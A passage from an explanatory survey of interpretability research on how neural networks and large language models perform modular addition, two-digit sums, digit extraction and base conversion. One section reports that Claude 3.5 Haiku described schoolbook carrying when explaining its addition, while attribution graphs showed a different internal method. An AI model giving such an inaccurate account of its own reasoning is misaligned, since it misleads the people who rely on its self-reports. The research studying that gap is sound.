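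*Where Grokking Happens* (2026) similarly describes grokking in small transformers as the recoding of an existing circuit rather than a sudden switch between modules. It also warns against treating its findings as a universal law.

It is less clear why training finds waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network's ability to add with Fourier features does not mean that training has to discover them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer. In their analysis, every neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest and comes to dominate. This explains how a neuron settles on one frequency, and why different networks end up with different ones.

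### The Clock and the Pizza

The identities for adding angles require the network to multiply cosines. This is awkward for an ordinary neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Attention can multiply more directly, because it multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, therefore compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant. Both learned addition modulo 59 and placed the numbers on circles. The researchers concluded that the standard network added angles using the identities above, a method they called the Clock, while the other used a different method, which they called the Pizza.

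The Pizza method starts with the same two points on the circle and takes their midpoint:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc into slices. To find the sum, the network has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The angle in the formula is only half the one needed, and the first factor can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. Absolute values can deal with both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t. Two ordinary neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The resulting score for candidate c is approximately

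|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between a and b. If the two points are directly opposite each other on the circle, the factor is zero and the method fails. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

Combining several circles helps because a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency may be close together at another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one circle, it got 32.8% of pairs right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. A single Pizza circle is therefore a heuristic, but all six together gave the right answer for every pair in the table.

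Opposite pairs would cause more trouble modulo 26. Numbers 13 apart are exactly opposite at every odd frequency, so all the odd frequencies fail for them. Even frequencies give equal scores to any two candidates 13 apart, so they cannot single out the right answer. Zhong and colleagues found another type of circle that could help. It doubles the angles, which brings opposite points together, and then combines them so that the sum is still right. These circles added little to the final answer in their own network, probably because 59 is odd and has no exactly opposite pairs.

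The two methods predict different behaviour, which Zhong and colleagues used to tell them apart:

- Under the Pizza method, the score of the correct answer should depend on the difference between a and b. They measured how much of the score's variation remained among pairs with the same difference, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.
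- The Pizza method adds the two input vectors together, so a small change to either vector should have the same effect on the scores. The effects were 99% similar in the constant-attention network and 33% similar in the standard one.
- When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

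Across networks with attention set between the two extremes, the measurements changed abruptly from Pizza-like to Clock-like as attention increased. In wider networks, this change occurred at a higher level of attention. Some networks, especially deeper ones, fitted neither description because they did not represent the numbers as points on circles.

### How the neurons vote

He and colleagues studied networks without attention and found that multiplication can come from an ordinary neuron's nonlinear response. If a neuron squares the input cos(wa) + cos(wb), the result contains 2 cos(wa) cos(wb), the product the identity needs. Ordinary neurons do not square their input, but they seem to be close enough. After training networks modulo 23, the researchers replaced the neurons' response with x², x⁴ or the absolute value of x, and accuracy stayed at 100%. With x or x³, which cannot supply the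 needed product, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance level.

Each neuron also produces unwanted terms that depend on where its wave begins. These largely cancel if the network has many neurons whose waves begin at different points. He and colleagues proved that with squaring neurons and perfectly balanced waves, only two false peaks remain, at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the correct answer, 8, scores 10.5 in suitable units. The false peaks at 6 and 10 score 4.75, and every other number scores −1. The correct answer's lead is the same for every pair of different numbers, and larger if the two numbers are equal.

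Each neuron's output in this network is a heuristic, but combining the outputs gives an exact procedure. The neurons differ from a loose collection of rules because a short formula describes all of them and explains why their errors cancel.

### One method or several?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these networks use versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us split a large modular problem into smaller ones. Modulo 26, a letter's remainders after division by 2 and by 13 identify it. For example, only G (6) and T (19) leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 13, and of those two only T is odd.

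For a prime modulus such as 59, which has no smaller factors, McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks use approximate groups instead. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on the circle at its frequency. The correct answer lies where the groups from different frequencies overlap.

This explains why a few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of n. Under their bound, 4 randomly chosen frequencies when n is 113, or 12 when n is a million, are enough to give an even chance that the correct answer leads by at least a tenth of the highest possible score. They also found logarithmic growth in trained networks, although a network with one hidden layer and no learned input vectors used nearly every available frequency. They do not know why adding learned vectors or more layers reduces the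 number so sharply.

The shared account is quite broad, because any neuron that follows a wave and outputs zero when the wave is negative will respond to a group of neighbours on the circle. McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits could compute these groups in different ways. Whether the two circuits use the same algorithm depends on which operations count as single steps, as with the two versions of Euclid's method.

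In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one labelled Clock and one labelled Pizza. In both, the inputs to the neurons formed the same filled disc, as the Pizza method predicts. They found the same similarity in hundreds of newly trained networks. Networks that received the two input vectors side by side instead formed a shape that kept a and b separate. The disc is a flattened version of that shape.

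This finding undermines the claim that standard attention produces a separate Clock algorithm, and suggests that the network adds the angles only after attention. It does not overturn the main findings of Nanda and colleagues, because the key frequencies, cosine scores and ablation results do not depend on where the network does the multiplication. A shared disc also does not by itself explain why Zhong and colleagues measured such different behaviour in the two types of network.

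Sager and colleagues still treat the Pizza as a separate method and did not find it in any of their networks that grokked. Those networks received the two numbers side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found no disc in that type of network either, so the two results are compatible.

Sager and colleagues also showed that networks can use very different numbers of neurons to carry out the same trigonometric method. With standard training, the network used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in its first hidden layer. When the researchers evened out the size of the training signal that each neuron received, the number rose to about 254. This is another reason not to judge an algorithm's compactness by counting parts.

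### How far this carries over to ciphers

These networks are tiny and learn only one task. They have a finite set of possible inputs, so researchers can test every one, but success on those inputs is not evidence that they can handle other numbers. The network trained modulo 113, for example, has no token for 114. Nanda and colleagues also needed a great deal of manual work to understand that network, and their progress measures apply only to this kind of task.

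A language model that decodes a cipher has to do much more than modular arithmetic, and its training also rewards different strategies. The small networks train on data in which every sum is equally common and most of the addition table is missing. A language model can gain a lot during training by memorising rot-13 and favouring likely words.

Researchers have found general circuits for ordinary addition in larger models, including one in Llama 3.1 8B that *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses, but a model with such a circuit might not use it on letters. The trigonometric method treats every shift as a single rotation, so rot-12 should be about as easy as rot-1. GPT-4's accuracy with written steps, however, fell for shifts towards the middle of the alphabet. A noisy network that used this method with frequencies 1, 5 and 7 would also confuse C with G or Y more often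 than with B or D, whereas a network that miscounted by one step would tend to give B or D in place of C.

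## How large language models add ordinary numbers

A circle can represent the last digit of an ordinary sum but not its size. On a ten-hour clock, 36 + 59 and 6 + 9 both end at 5, so a network that answers 95 must also represent roughly how large the sum is. Large language models can add two-digit numbers in one forward pass, but researchers disagree about how. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that the models combine many narrow rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that the models rotate numbers, much as the small modular networks do. Both groups examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two open models with six to seven billion parameters, so the choice of models alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

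GPT-J has a single token for each number up to 361, and Llama 3 has one for each number up to about 1,000. The network therefore receives 36 as one unit, not as a 3 and a 6, and has to output 95 as one unit too. The schoolbook method works on columns of digits, which the network would first have to extract.

### Numbers as waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that the vectors for number tokens in many pretrained models contain strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, even before any training specifically on sums. A wave of period 10 has the same value at 5, 15 and 95, so it tracks the last digit. A wave of period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

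For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The model answered 99.74% of new questions correctly. Between layers 20 and 30, the logit lens rarely showed the exact answer but often showed a number within 10 of it. For 15 + 93, one feed-forward layer added more to the scores of all even numbers, while most of the others added more to the scores of numbers near 108. Many attention layers added more to the scores of numbers with the right remainder after division by 5 or 10. The five strongest waves in the final scores were enough to produce a peak at 108.

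The same network, when trained on sums starting from random weights, developed no short waves and was less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues gave the untrained network the pretrained one's number vectors, it learned to answer every test question correctly. The untrained network had lacked a good representation of numbers, which the pretrained model had acquired from ordinary text.

Kantamneni and Tegmark added size to the waves. They described a model's internal state for a number a as

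helix(a) = C × (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The bracket holds nine values, which are a itself and a sine and cosine for each of the four periods. The fitted matrix C maps them into the residual stream. With only one period, the values would trace a helix, circling and rising as a increases.

They tested the helix description by activation patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then overwrote its state for that number with the state for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Using a helix approximation of the right state, with only nine values, raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula doesn't succeed just because it is flexible.

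In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later ones turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock, but the name is a hypothesis because they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. They also found that the sum's helix explained less in Llama 3.1 8B, although that model was the most accurate of the three they studied. It got 98% of all two-digit sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J.

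### Why errors of ten are common

On the circle of period 10, neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart. The number 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5. On the circle of period 100, the same sum ends at 342 degrees, the position of 95. If each circle scores the candidates with a cosine, as in the modular networks, and all four have equal weight (a trained network might weight them differently), the scores are:

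| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 0.998 | 1.116 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.809 | 3.809 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The three short periods cannot separate 95 from 85 or 105, and the long one does so only weakly. No circle here separates 95 from 195, so that has to come from the straight part of the helix or from a longer wave. (Kantamneni and Tegmark found waves of period 200 in what GPT-J's neurons add to the answer scores, and suggest this purpose for them.)

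A noisy network that worked this way should be off by ten much more often than by one, and GPT-J is. Of its wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high.

A forgotten carry would also make an answer ten too low. If forgotten carries caused these errors, they should be more common when the last digits add up to ten or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. They attribute the errors to the late layers, which raise the scores of all numbers with the right last digit. A slight general bias toward smaller numbers would explain why answers are more often too low than too high.

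The circles still seem to be useful, because a straight line alone represents size too coarsely to distinguish 94 from 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's states for the numbers from 0 to 99, and the fit was excellent (R² = 0.997). But adding positions along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

### Neurons that each favour some answers

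Nikankin and colleagues started from the neurons instead of the number vectors. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, using prompts it answered correctly, such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. A linear probe could recover the answer at that position only from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers looked for the calculation in the feed-forward layers of the model's second half.

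About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep the model's answers correct. Many of these neurons responded to patterns that a person can describe. One was active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even, or when the result had a certain remainder or matched a pattern of digits. For 226 − 68, each matching neuron adds a little to the score of 158, and together they give it the highest score.

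The researchers then automated the labelling. A neuron counted as following a rule if the prompts that most strongly activated it overlapped enough with the prompts the rule covers. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the prompts it covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and had less effect on other prompts. The model often still answered correctly without one rule because several others supported the right answer.

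Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 prompts that Llama answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons matched the prompts it got wrong, although the researchers had suspected that too few rules covered them. The neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly weaker on those prompts.

Nikankin and colleagues tracked the rules through published snapshots of Pythia's training and found that they built up gradually. Switching off the matching neurons ruined the answers from the first snapshot with good arithmetic onward. They found no sign of an earlier mechanism that the rules replaced. The small modular networks, by contrast, memorised their training pairs before they generalised.

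### Tracing 36 + 59 through Claude

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, computed one sum. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to many kinds of prompt.

The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features that contributed to one answer and how strongly each influenced the next. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute for Haiku's feed-forward layers. The substitute has 30 million features, few of which are active at once. For each prompt, the graph links the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. The researchers remove the weak links and group similar features by hand.

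In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. Another path works out the last digit. Features for numbers that end in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates one for sums that end in 5. A third path tracks size with moderate precision. The paths combine in the last layers, where 95 gets the highest score.

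Neither path could give the answer alone. Sums near 92 include 91, 93 and 95, and sums that end in 5 include 85, 95 and 105. If s is the estimated size and d the last digit, the number that ends in d and lies closest to s is

answer = d + 10 × round((s − d)/10)

where "round" means to the nearest whole number. With s = 92 and d = 5, the bracket is 8.7, which rounds to 9 and gives 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 gives the same answer. But if the size path produced 89, the bracket would be 8.4, which rounds to 8, and the answer would be 85. An estimate that is six too low thus causes an error of exactly ten. Haiku adds up scores instead of rounding, but the same limit applies in spirit: the size path has to favour 95 over 85 and 105.

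The estimate must therefore be less than five away from the true sum. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten isn't accurate enough. For 34 + 54 it gives 30 + 50 = 80, and the closest number that ends in 8 is 78, ten less than the right answer. For 36 + 59 it gives 40 + 60 = 100, exactly halfway between 95 and 105.

Estimating the size of a sum is only a heuristic, but combining the estimate with the sum's last digit is an exact procedure if the estimate is always close enough. The graph for one sum can't show whether Haiku's estimates are that close for every sum.

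### Checking the two paths

The graph describes the substitute model, so the team tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path weakened but the size path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. The answer ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does, as if the 9 had replaced the missing 6. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. Suppressing the features for rough size weakened the size path but did not affect the last-digit path.

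The "6 + 9" feature is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, Haiku has to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with the "9 + 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998. Haiku reuses the same entry of an addition table in different settings, as a general procedure would.

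Such a graph leaves out several things. The substitute's reconstruction error in Haiku averaged about 22%, and the graph puts the difference on each prompt into error nodes that nobody can interpret. It also takes Haiku's attention patterns as given, so it shows what information attention moved between positions but not why. Removing weak links and grouping features by hand loses more detail. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes.

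### Haiku's account of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. Its answer described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens to get 9. But the graph for the same question again showed the features for rough size and last digits.

The explanation is partly right, because Haiku does combine the 6 and the 9, but nothing in the graph corresponds to the carry. In the schoolbook method, the tens depend on the result of the ones, whereas Haiku's size path still worked when the researchers suppressed the features for a last digit. That path needs no separate carry, because its estimate of about 92 already includes the extra ten.

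Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. A model's fluent description of carrying is therefore weak evidence that it carries. Its claim to have moved each letter of a cipher back by three is weak evidence too, since tutorials contain the same explanation. However, this was one exchange, and Haiku explained its method only after it had answered. When a model writes out the carrying steps before answering, those steps can affect the answer, so they may partly describe how the model reached it.

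### Do the accounts conflict?

Many of the heuristics could be pieces of a single periodic code. Suppose a neuron follows a wave of period 10 and is active only at the peak, when the sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would label it a remainder rule. Another neuron could follow a wave of period 100 that peaks at 95 and be active for sums from 80 to 110, which would look like a range rule.

The two descriptions predict different behaviour on other sums. The neuron with the long wave would also be active from 0 to 10 and from 180 upwards, where the wave repeats, while a true range neuron would not. Finding that 91% of neurons match some rule doesn't show which description is correct, because slices of a wave would match too.

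Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons. Replacing the real values with the fitted ones preserved about 75% of the performance, so the waves describe much but not all of what these neurons do. Ameisen and colleagues found evidence for both views in Haiku. Its features for size and last digits resemble a coarse and a fine version of the helix method, and many also work like the rules that Nikankin and colleagues described. But some important features, such as one for sums that begin with 9, don't fit a wave.

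The idea that the rules form an unordered bag is harder to defend. An ordinary neuron adds up its inputs, so if it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the two pairs of sums have the same total input. So it can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an intermediate step has to come first, and in Haiku the "6 + 9" feature is such a step. Llama's neurons multiply two totals together, which loosens this limit. A rule about the result therefore often depends on earlier rules that partly work it out.

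Researchers also disagree about which parts of the network do the addition. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the calculation of remainders to attention, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the combining of the numbers to the feed-forward layers. The two studies used different models and measurements. Zhou and colleagues measured what each layer adds to the answer scores, but an attention head can add a strong wave to those scores by passing on what an earlier feed-forward layer computed. Kantamneni and Tegmark found several such heads in GPT-J.

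Later work has added detail without settling the dispute. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier studies into evidence for algorithms and evidence for heuristics. It also cites Levy and Geva, who found separate groups of neurons for each decimal place and used this to explain why models often get a single digit wrong. An answer that is off by ten usually has one wrong digit, so GPT-J's errors fit this explanation as well as they fit the helix account.

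*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) classified neurons in three Llama models in the same way, using calculations written as symbols, as code and in words. The rules assigned to neurons largely agreed across the three forms, though the paper notes that requiring exactly the same type of rule is a stricter test. This agreement is easier to explain if the rules belong to a shared arithmetic procedure than if each model learned separate tricks for each form.

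All the large models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may add differently.

### A small network that carries

Networks trained only on arithmetic do learn the schoolbook method of carrying. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers, with each digit as a separate token. After training on 1.8 million of the ten billion possible sums, it answered new ones with low loss, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

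The network writes the answer from left to right, so it has to work out each carry before it writes the digits that cause it. For a digit in the middle of the answer, its three attention heads collect information from three columns:

1. One head adds the two digits in the column itself and keeps the last digit of the result.
2. Another head looks one column to the right and distinguishes three cases: the digits add up to ten or more, to exactly nine, or to less.
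3. The remaining head looks two columns to the right and checks whether the digits there add up to ten or more.

A column that adds up to nine matters because it passes on a carry that arrives from its right. The heads produce 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez believe that the feed-forward layer stores the correct digit for each, although they did not prove this experimentally. Ablation supports the role they give to the head that adds the column's own digits. Removing it raised the loss on sums that need no carry from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08.

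The procedure handles 45 + 55. The ones produce a carry, the tens add up to nine and pass it on, and the network's attention heads read both columns when it writes the hundreds digit. In 445 + 555, the carry from the ones has to pass through two columns that each add up to nine before it reaches the thousands. When the network works out the thousands digit, its heads read those two columns but not the ones, so it misses the carry. It would therefore write 0000 instead of 1000. Quirke and Barez predicted this weakness from their analysis, then confirmed that the network has high loss on such sums.

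A carry passes through two or more columns whose digits add to nine in only about one in 75 random five-digit sums. A network that failed on exactly these sums would still score nearly 99% on a random test. Its steps look much more like an algorithm than Haiku's do, but they are not an exact procedure for five-digit addition because they fail on these sums. Haiku's two paths look like heuristics, but they would be exact if its estimate of the sum's size were always close enough.

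The methods should also fail on different sums. The small network has trouble with long chains of nines, while GPT-J's errors of ten showed no clear link to carrying. Tokenization may explain part of this difference, since the small network receives separate digits and GPT-J receives whole numbers. Nikankin and colleagues note that studying models that read one digit at a time might lead to different conclusions.

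Training data may matter too. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained to multiply numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. The network uses the space to represent the carry into the next digit. According to the paper, this result is consistent with the heuristics found in large models, because the large models' training data did not force them to learn a systematic carry.

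## Digits, conversion and other tasks in different number bases

The sums in the last section were all in decimal. Writing a number in another base changes its digits but not its value, much as a cipher changes the letters of a message but not its meaning. The base acts as the key. Base 16 uses the digits 0 to 9 and then A to F for ten to fifteen, so 255 becomes FF. The same short arithmetic procedure works in every base, but most numbers in ordinary text are decimal, so a network that has learned only heuristics for decimal should do badly in other bases.

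### Picking out one digit

Let N be the number, B the base and D the position of the digit, counting from 0 at the right. The digit is

digit = floor(N / B^D) mod B

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. Dividing by B^D moves the digit to the units place. Rounding down removes everything to its right, and the remainder after division by B removes everything to its left. For 255 in base 16:

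| D | B^D | N / B^D | Rounded down | Remainder mod 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers can use the formula to identify the intermediate quantities that a network would hold if it worked this way. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained three ten-layer transformers on this task alone, with numbers from 0 to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. Each network received the digits of N, then B, then D, and output the answer as two decimal digits (15, not F).

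The test paired each of 100 numbers with each of five bases, and none of these pairings appeared in training. On average, the networks answered 99.83% of the questions correctly, and two made no mistakes.

The test is less demanding than it sounds, because training covered 28,000 of the 29,000 possible pairs of number and base, including about 900 of the 1,000 numbers in each of the five test bases. Most test numbers therefore had both neighbours in the training data in the same base, and a network might work out some digits from them. Darade and Thorat say the score doesn't prove generalisation beyond the trained range.

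### What the probes found

Linear probes recovered the formula's quantities in roughly the order the formula computes them. The probes worked best at the D token, which comes after N and B in the prompt and can draw on both. After the first layer, they recovered B^D almost perfectly there, with an R² of 1.00 (1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). After the third layer, they recovered N / B^D with an R² of 0.96, both before and after rounding down. They recovered the final answer best near the end of the network, at the position that produces the answer's second digit.

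These results suggest that the network works through the formula step by step. Darade and Thorat ran two controls to check this interpretation. In one, they tried to predict each quantity directly from the raw values of N, B and D. The R² was only 0.25 for B^D, 0.50 for the two versions of the quotient and 0.33 for the answer, so the probes had found more than simple correlations with the input.

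The other control weakened the step-by-step account more. It repeated the probing on untrained networks with random initial weights, and the probes could still recover the intermediate quantities quite well, sometimes nearly as well as after training. An untrained network has learned no formula, but its random layers still mix N, B and D in many ways, so a probe can probably approximate N / B^D by weighting the network's 384 activations.

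Training improved the readings, but unevenly. For B^D, it closed 98% of the gap between the untrained network's R² and a perfect R², and for the answer it closed 89%. It made the least difference for the quotients, closing at most 33% of the gap, although division is the central step of the formula.

### What the output reads

To find out which information the network uses, Darade and Thorat blocked attention from the output positions to the D token in some or all layers and changed nothing else.

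| Layers with the D token blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First | 99.8% |
| First two | 73.1% |
| First three | 55.9% |
| Last six | 99.8% |
| Last eight | 91.0% |
| Last nine | 35.1% |
| All ten | 32.1% |

The second layer matters most. Blocking it in addition to the first lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points, and blocking it in addition to the last eight lowered accuracy by 56. In that layer, the output positions read what the D token's position held after the first layer, before the quotients were clearest. With all ten layers blocked, the network had N and B but no direct access to D, and its 32% accuracy may be roughly what it could get by guessing which digit was requested.

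Blocking attention can push a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so they also tried activation patching. They ran the network on one question but let the output positions read the D token's state from another question, the donor. Suppose the original question asks for the units digit of 100 in base 16. Since 100 is 6 × 16 + 4, the answer is 4. The table gives a made-up donor of each kind with the measured results:

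| Donor differs in | Example of a donor question | Kept its own answer | Gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | units digit of 255 in base 16 (15) | 100% | 0% |
| B | units digit of 100 in base 7 (2) | 100% | 0% |
| D | next digit of 100 in base 16 (6) | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions used the D token only to learn which digit to report, even though probes could also read N / B^D and B^D there. Patching in a donor with a different N never changed the answer, as it would have if the output positions took N / B^D from that token. A donor with a different base had no effect either, so they can't be relying on the token for B^D. Patching the second layer alone gave the donor's answer 68% of the time, so the other layers also carry some of the information about which digit to report.

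The quotient might still have formed elsewhere on the way to the output. Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task, and found that about 20% of the candidates preserved 93.4% accuracy. In these reduced networks, N, B and D reached the output positions by mostly separate routes. Of the 18 routes found in any of the three networks, 17 were in all three.

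These results rule out one version of the staged calculation, in which the network computes the quotient at the D token and passes it on. The output positions receive N, B and D, so the network could still divide, round down and take the remainder there. It could also use rotations, a table or a mixture of partial rules. Nobody has analyzed this final computation, so we don't know whether the network's near-perfect score comes from an exact procedure.

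### Converting whole numbers

Writing out every digit in the new base turned out to be much harder. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained small transformers to convert numbers up to a trillion from one of 14 bases into base 2, 8, 24 or 32. Each network saw 700 million examples. They report that only 8 of 108 networks reached 98% accuracy. (The pairs they list, with two networks for each, would make 112.)

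| Conversion | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 to 2, 4 to 8 and 4 to 32 | at least 98% (six networks) |
| 12 to 24 | at least 98% (two networks) |
| 4 to 24 | 47% (two networks) |
| 36 to 24 | 11% and 1% |
| All others | under 0.2% |

Some conversions are easy because they work on one block of digits at a time. Converting from base 4 to base 2 turns each digit into two bits, so 3 becomes 11 wherever it appears. Converting from base 4 to base 8 turns three digits into two, because 4³ and 8² are both 64. For example, 255 is 3333 in base 4. Splitting this from the right and padding with zeros gives 003 and 333, which become 03 and 77, so 255 is 377 in base 8. Converting from base 4 to base 32 turns five digits into two. Base64 regroups digits in the same way, and a network can do this with a small table as long as it keeps track of where each block starts.

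Block conversion works when some power of one base equals some power of the other. Among the 56 pairs of bases, only those that pair 4 with 2, 8 or 32 meet this condition, and all six networks trained on them succeeded. Block conversion therefore accounts for six of the eight successes.

Charton and Narayanan give a different rule, that the networks learn to convert only when one base is a multiple of the other, but their own results don't fit it. Networks converting from base 12, 22, 36, 42 or 56 into base 2, or from base 3 into base 24, all scored under 0.2%, even though the larger base in each pair is a multiple of the smaller.

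The two successes from base 12 to base 24 need another explanation, because no power of 12 equals a power of 24. The conversion is still fairly local. The last digit in base 24 depends only on the last two digits in base 12. If the second-to-last base-12 digit is even, the last digit stays the same, and if it is odd, the last digit increases by 12. For numbers up to a trillion, each base-12 digit contributes to at most three consecutive base-24 digits, apart from carries. A network could combine small tables with some carrying, although nobody has checked whether these two do.

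In conversion from base 9 to base 2, the last bit depends on every input digit because all powers of 9 are odd, so misreading a single digit by one flips it. But locality can't be the whole explanation for the networks' accuracy, because every input digit also affects the last output digit in conversion from base 4 to base 24, and the networks doing that conversion still got 47% right.

As with long ciphertexts, exact-match scoring may hide partial success. A number near a trillion has 40 bits, and a network that independently got each bit right 85% of the time would get the whole number right only about 0.15% of the time.

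### A calculation with two loops

Charton and Narayanan ran the conversion tests to explain why their networks had done surprisingly well on a harder task, computing "long steps" in the Collatz sequence. In this sequence, a famous puzzle in number theory, an even number n is followed by n/2 and an odd number by (3n + 1)/2. A long step takes one odd number to another by applying the odd rule until the result is even, then halving until it is odd again.

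From 9, the odd rule gives 14, and halving gives 7:

9 → 14 → 7

From 7, it takes three uses of the odd rule to reach an even number, and then one halving:

7 → 11 → 17 → 26 → 13

A program for this needs two loops, one for the up-steps and one for the halvings, and has to work out how often to run each. If there are k up-steps and h halvings, the result is

((3/2)^k × (n + 1) − 1) / 2^h

For n = 7, k is 3 and h is 1. The calculation is then (3/2)³ × 8 = 27, 27 − 1 = 26, and 26 / 2 = 13. The arithmetic is simple once k and h are known.

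The researchers trained one network for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million pairs with odd inputs up to a trillion. The network had to output the result directly, without writing the steps in between. The best ones were right 99.7% of the time, but accuracy depended heavily on the base:

| Accuracy | Bases |
|---|---|
| 99.5% or more | 8, 12, 16, 24, 32, 36, 48 |
| 95% to 99.5% | 2, 4, 6, 10, 18, 20, 28, 40, 44, 52, 54, 56 |
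| 88% to 95% | 14, 22, 26, 30, 33, 34, 42, 46, 50 |
| 81% to 83% | 9, 15, 17, 38, 45 |
| 70% to 72% | 7, 21, 23, 25, 27, 31, 39, 41, 47, 49, 51 |
| 55% to 66% | 5, 13, 19, 29, 35, 37, 43, 53, 55, 57 |
| 37% | 11 |
| 25% | 3 |

Even bases did better because k and h depend on how the number ends in binary. The number of up-steps is the number of consecutive 1s at the right-hand end, so 7 (111 in binary) takes three and 9 (1001) takes one. The bits just before those determine the number of halvings. Charton and Narayanan proved that the last k + h + 1 bits are enough to determine both k and h. In base 24, the last digit alone gives the last three bits, whereas in an odd base even the last two bits depend on every digit.

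### What 81% means here

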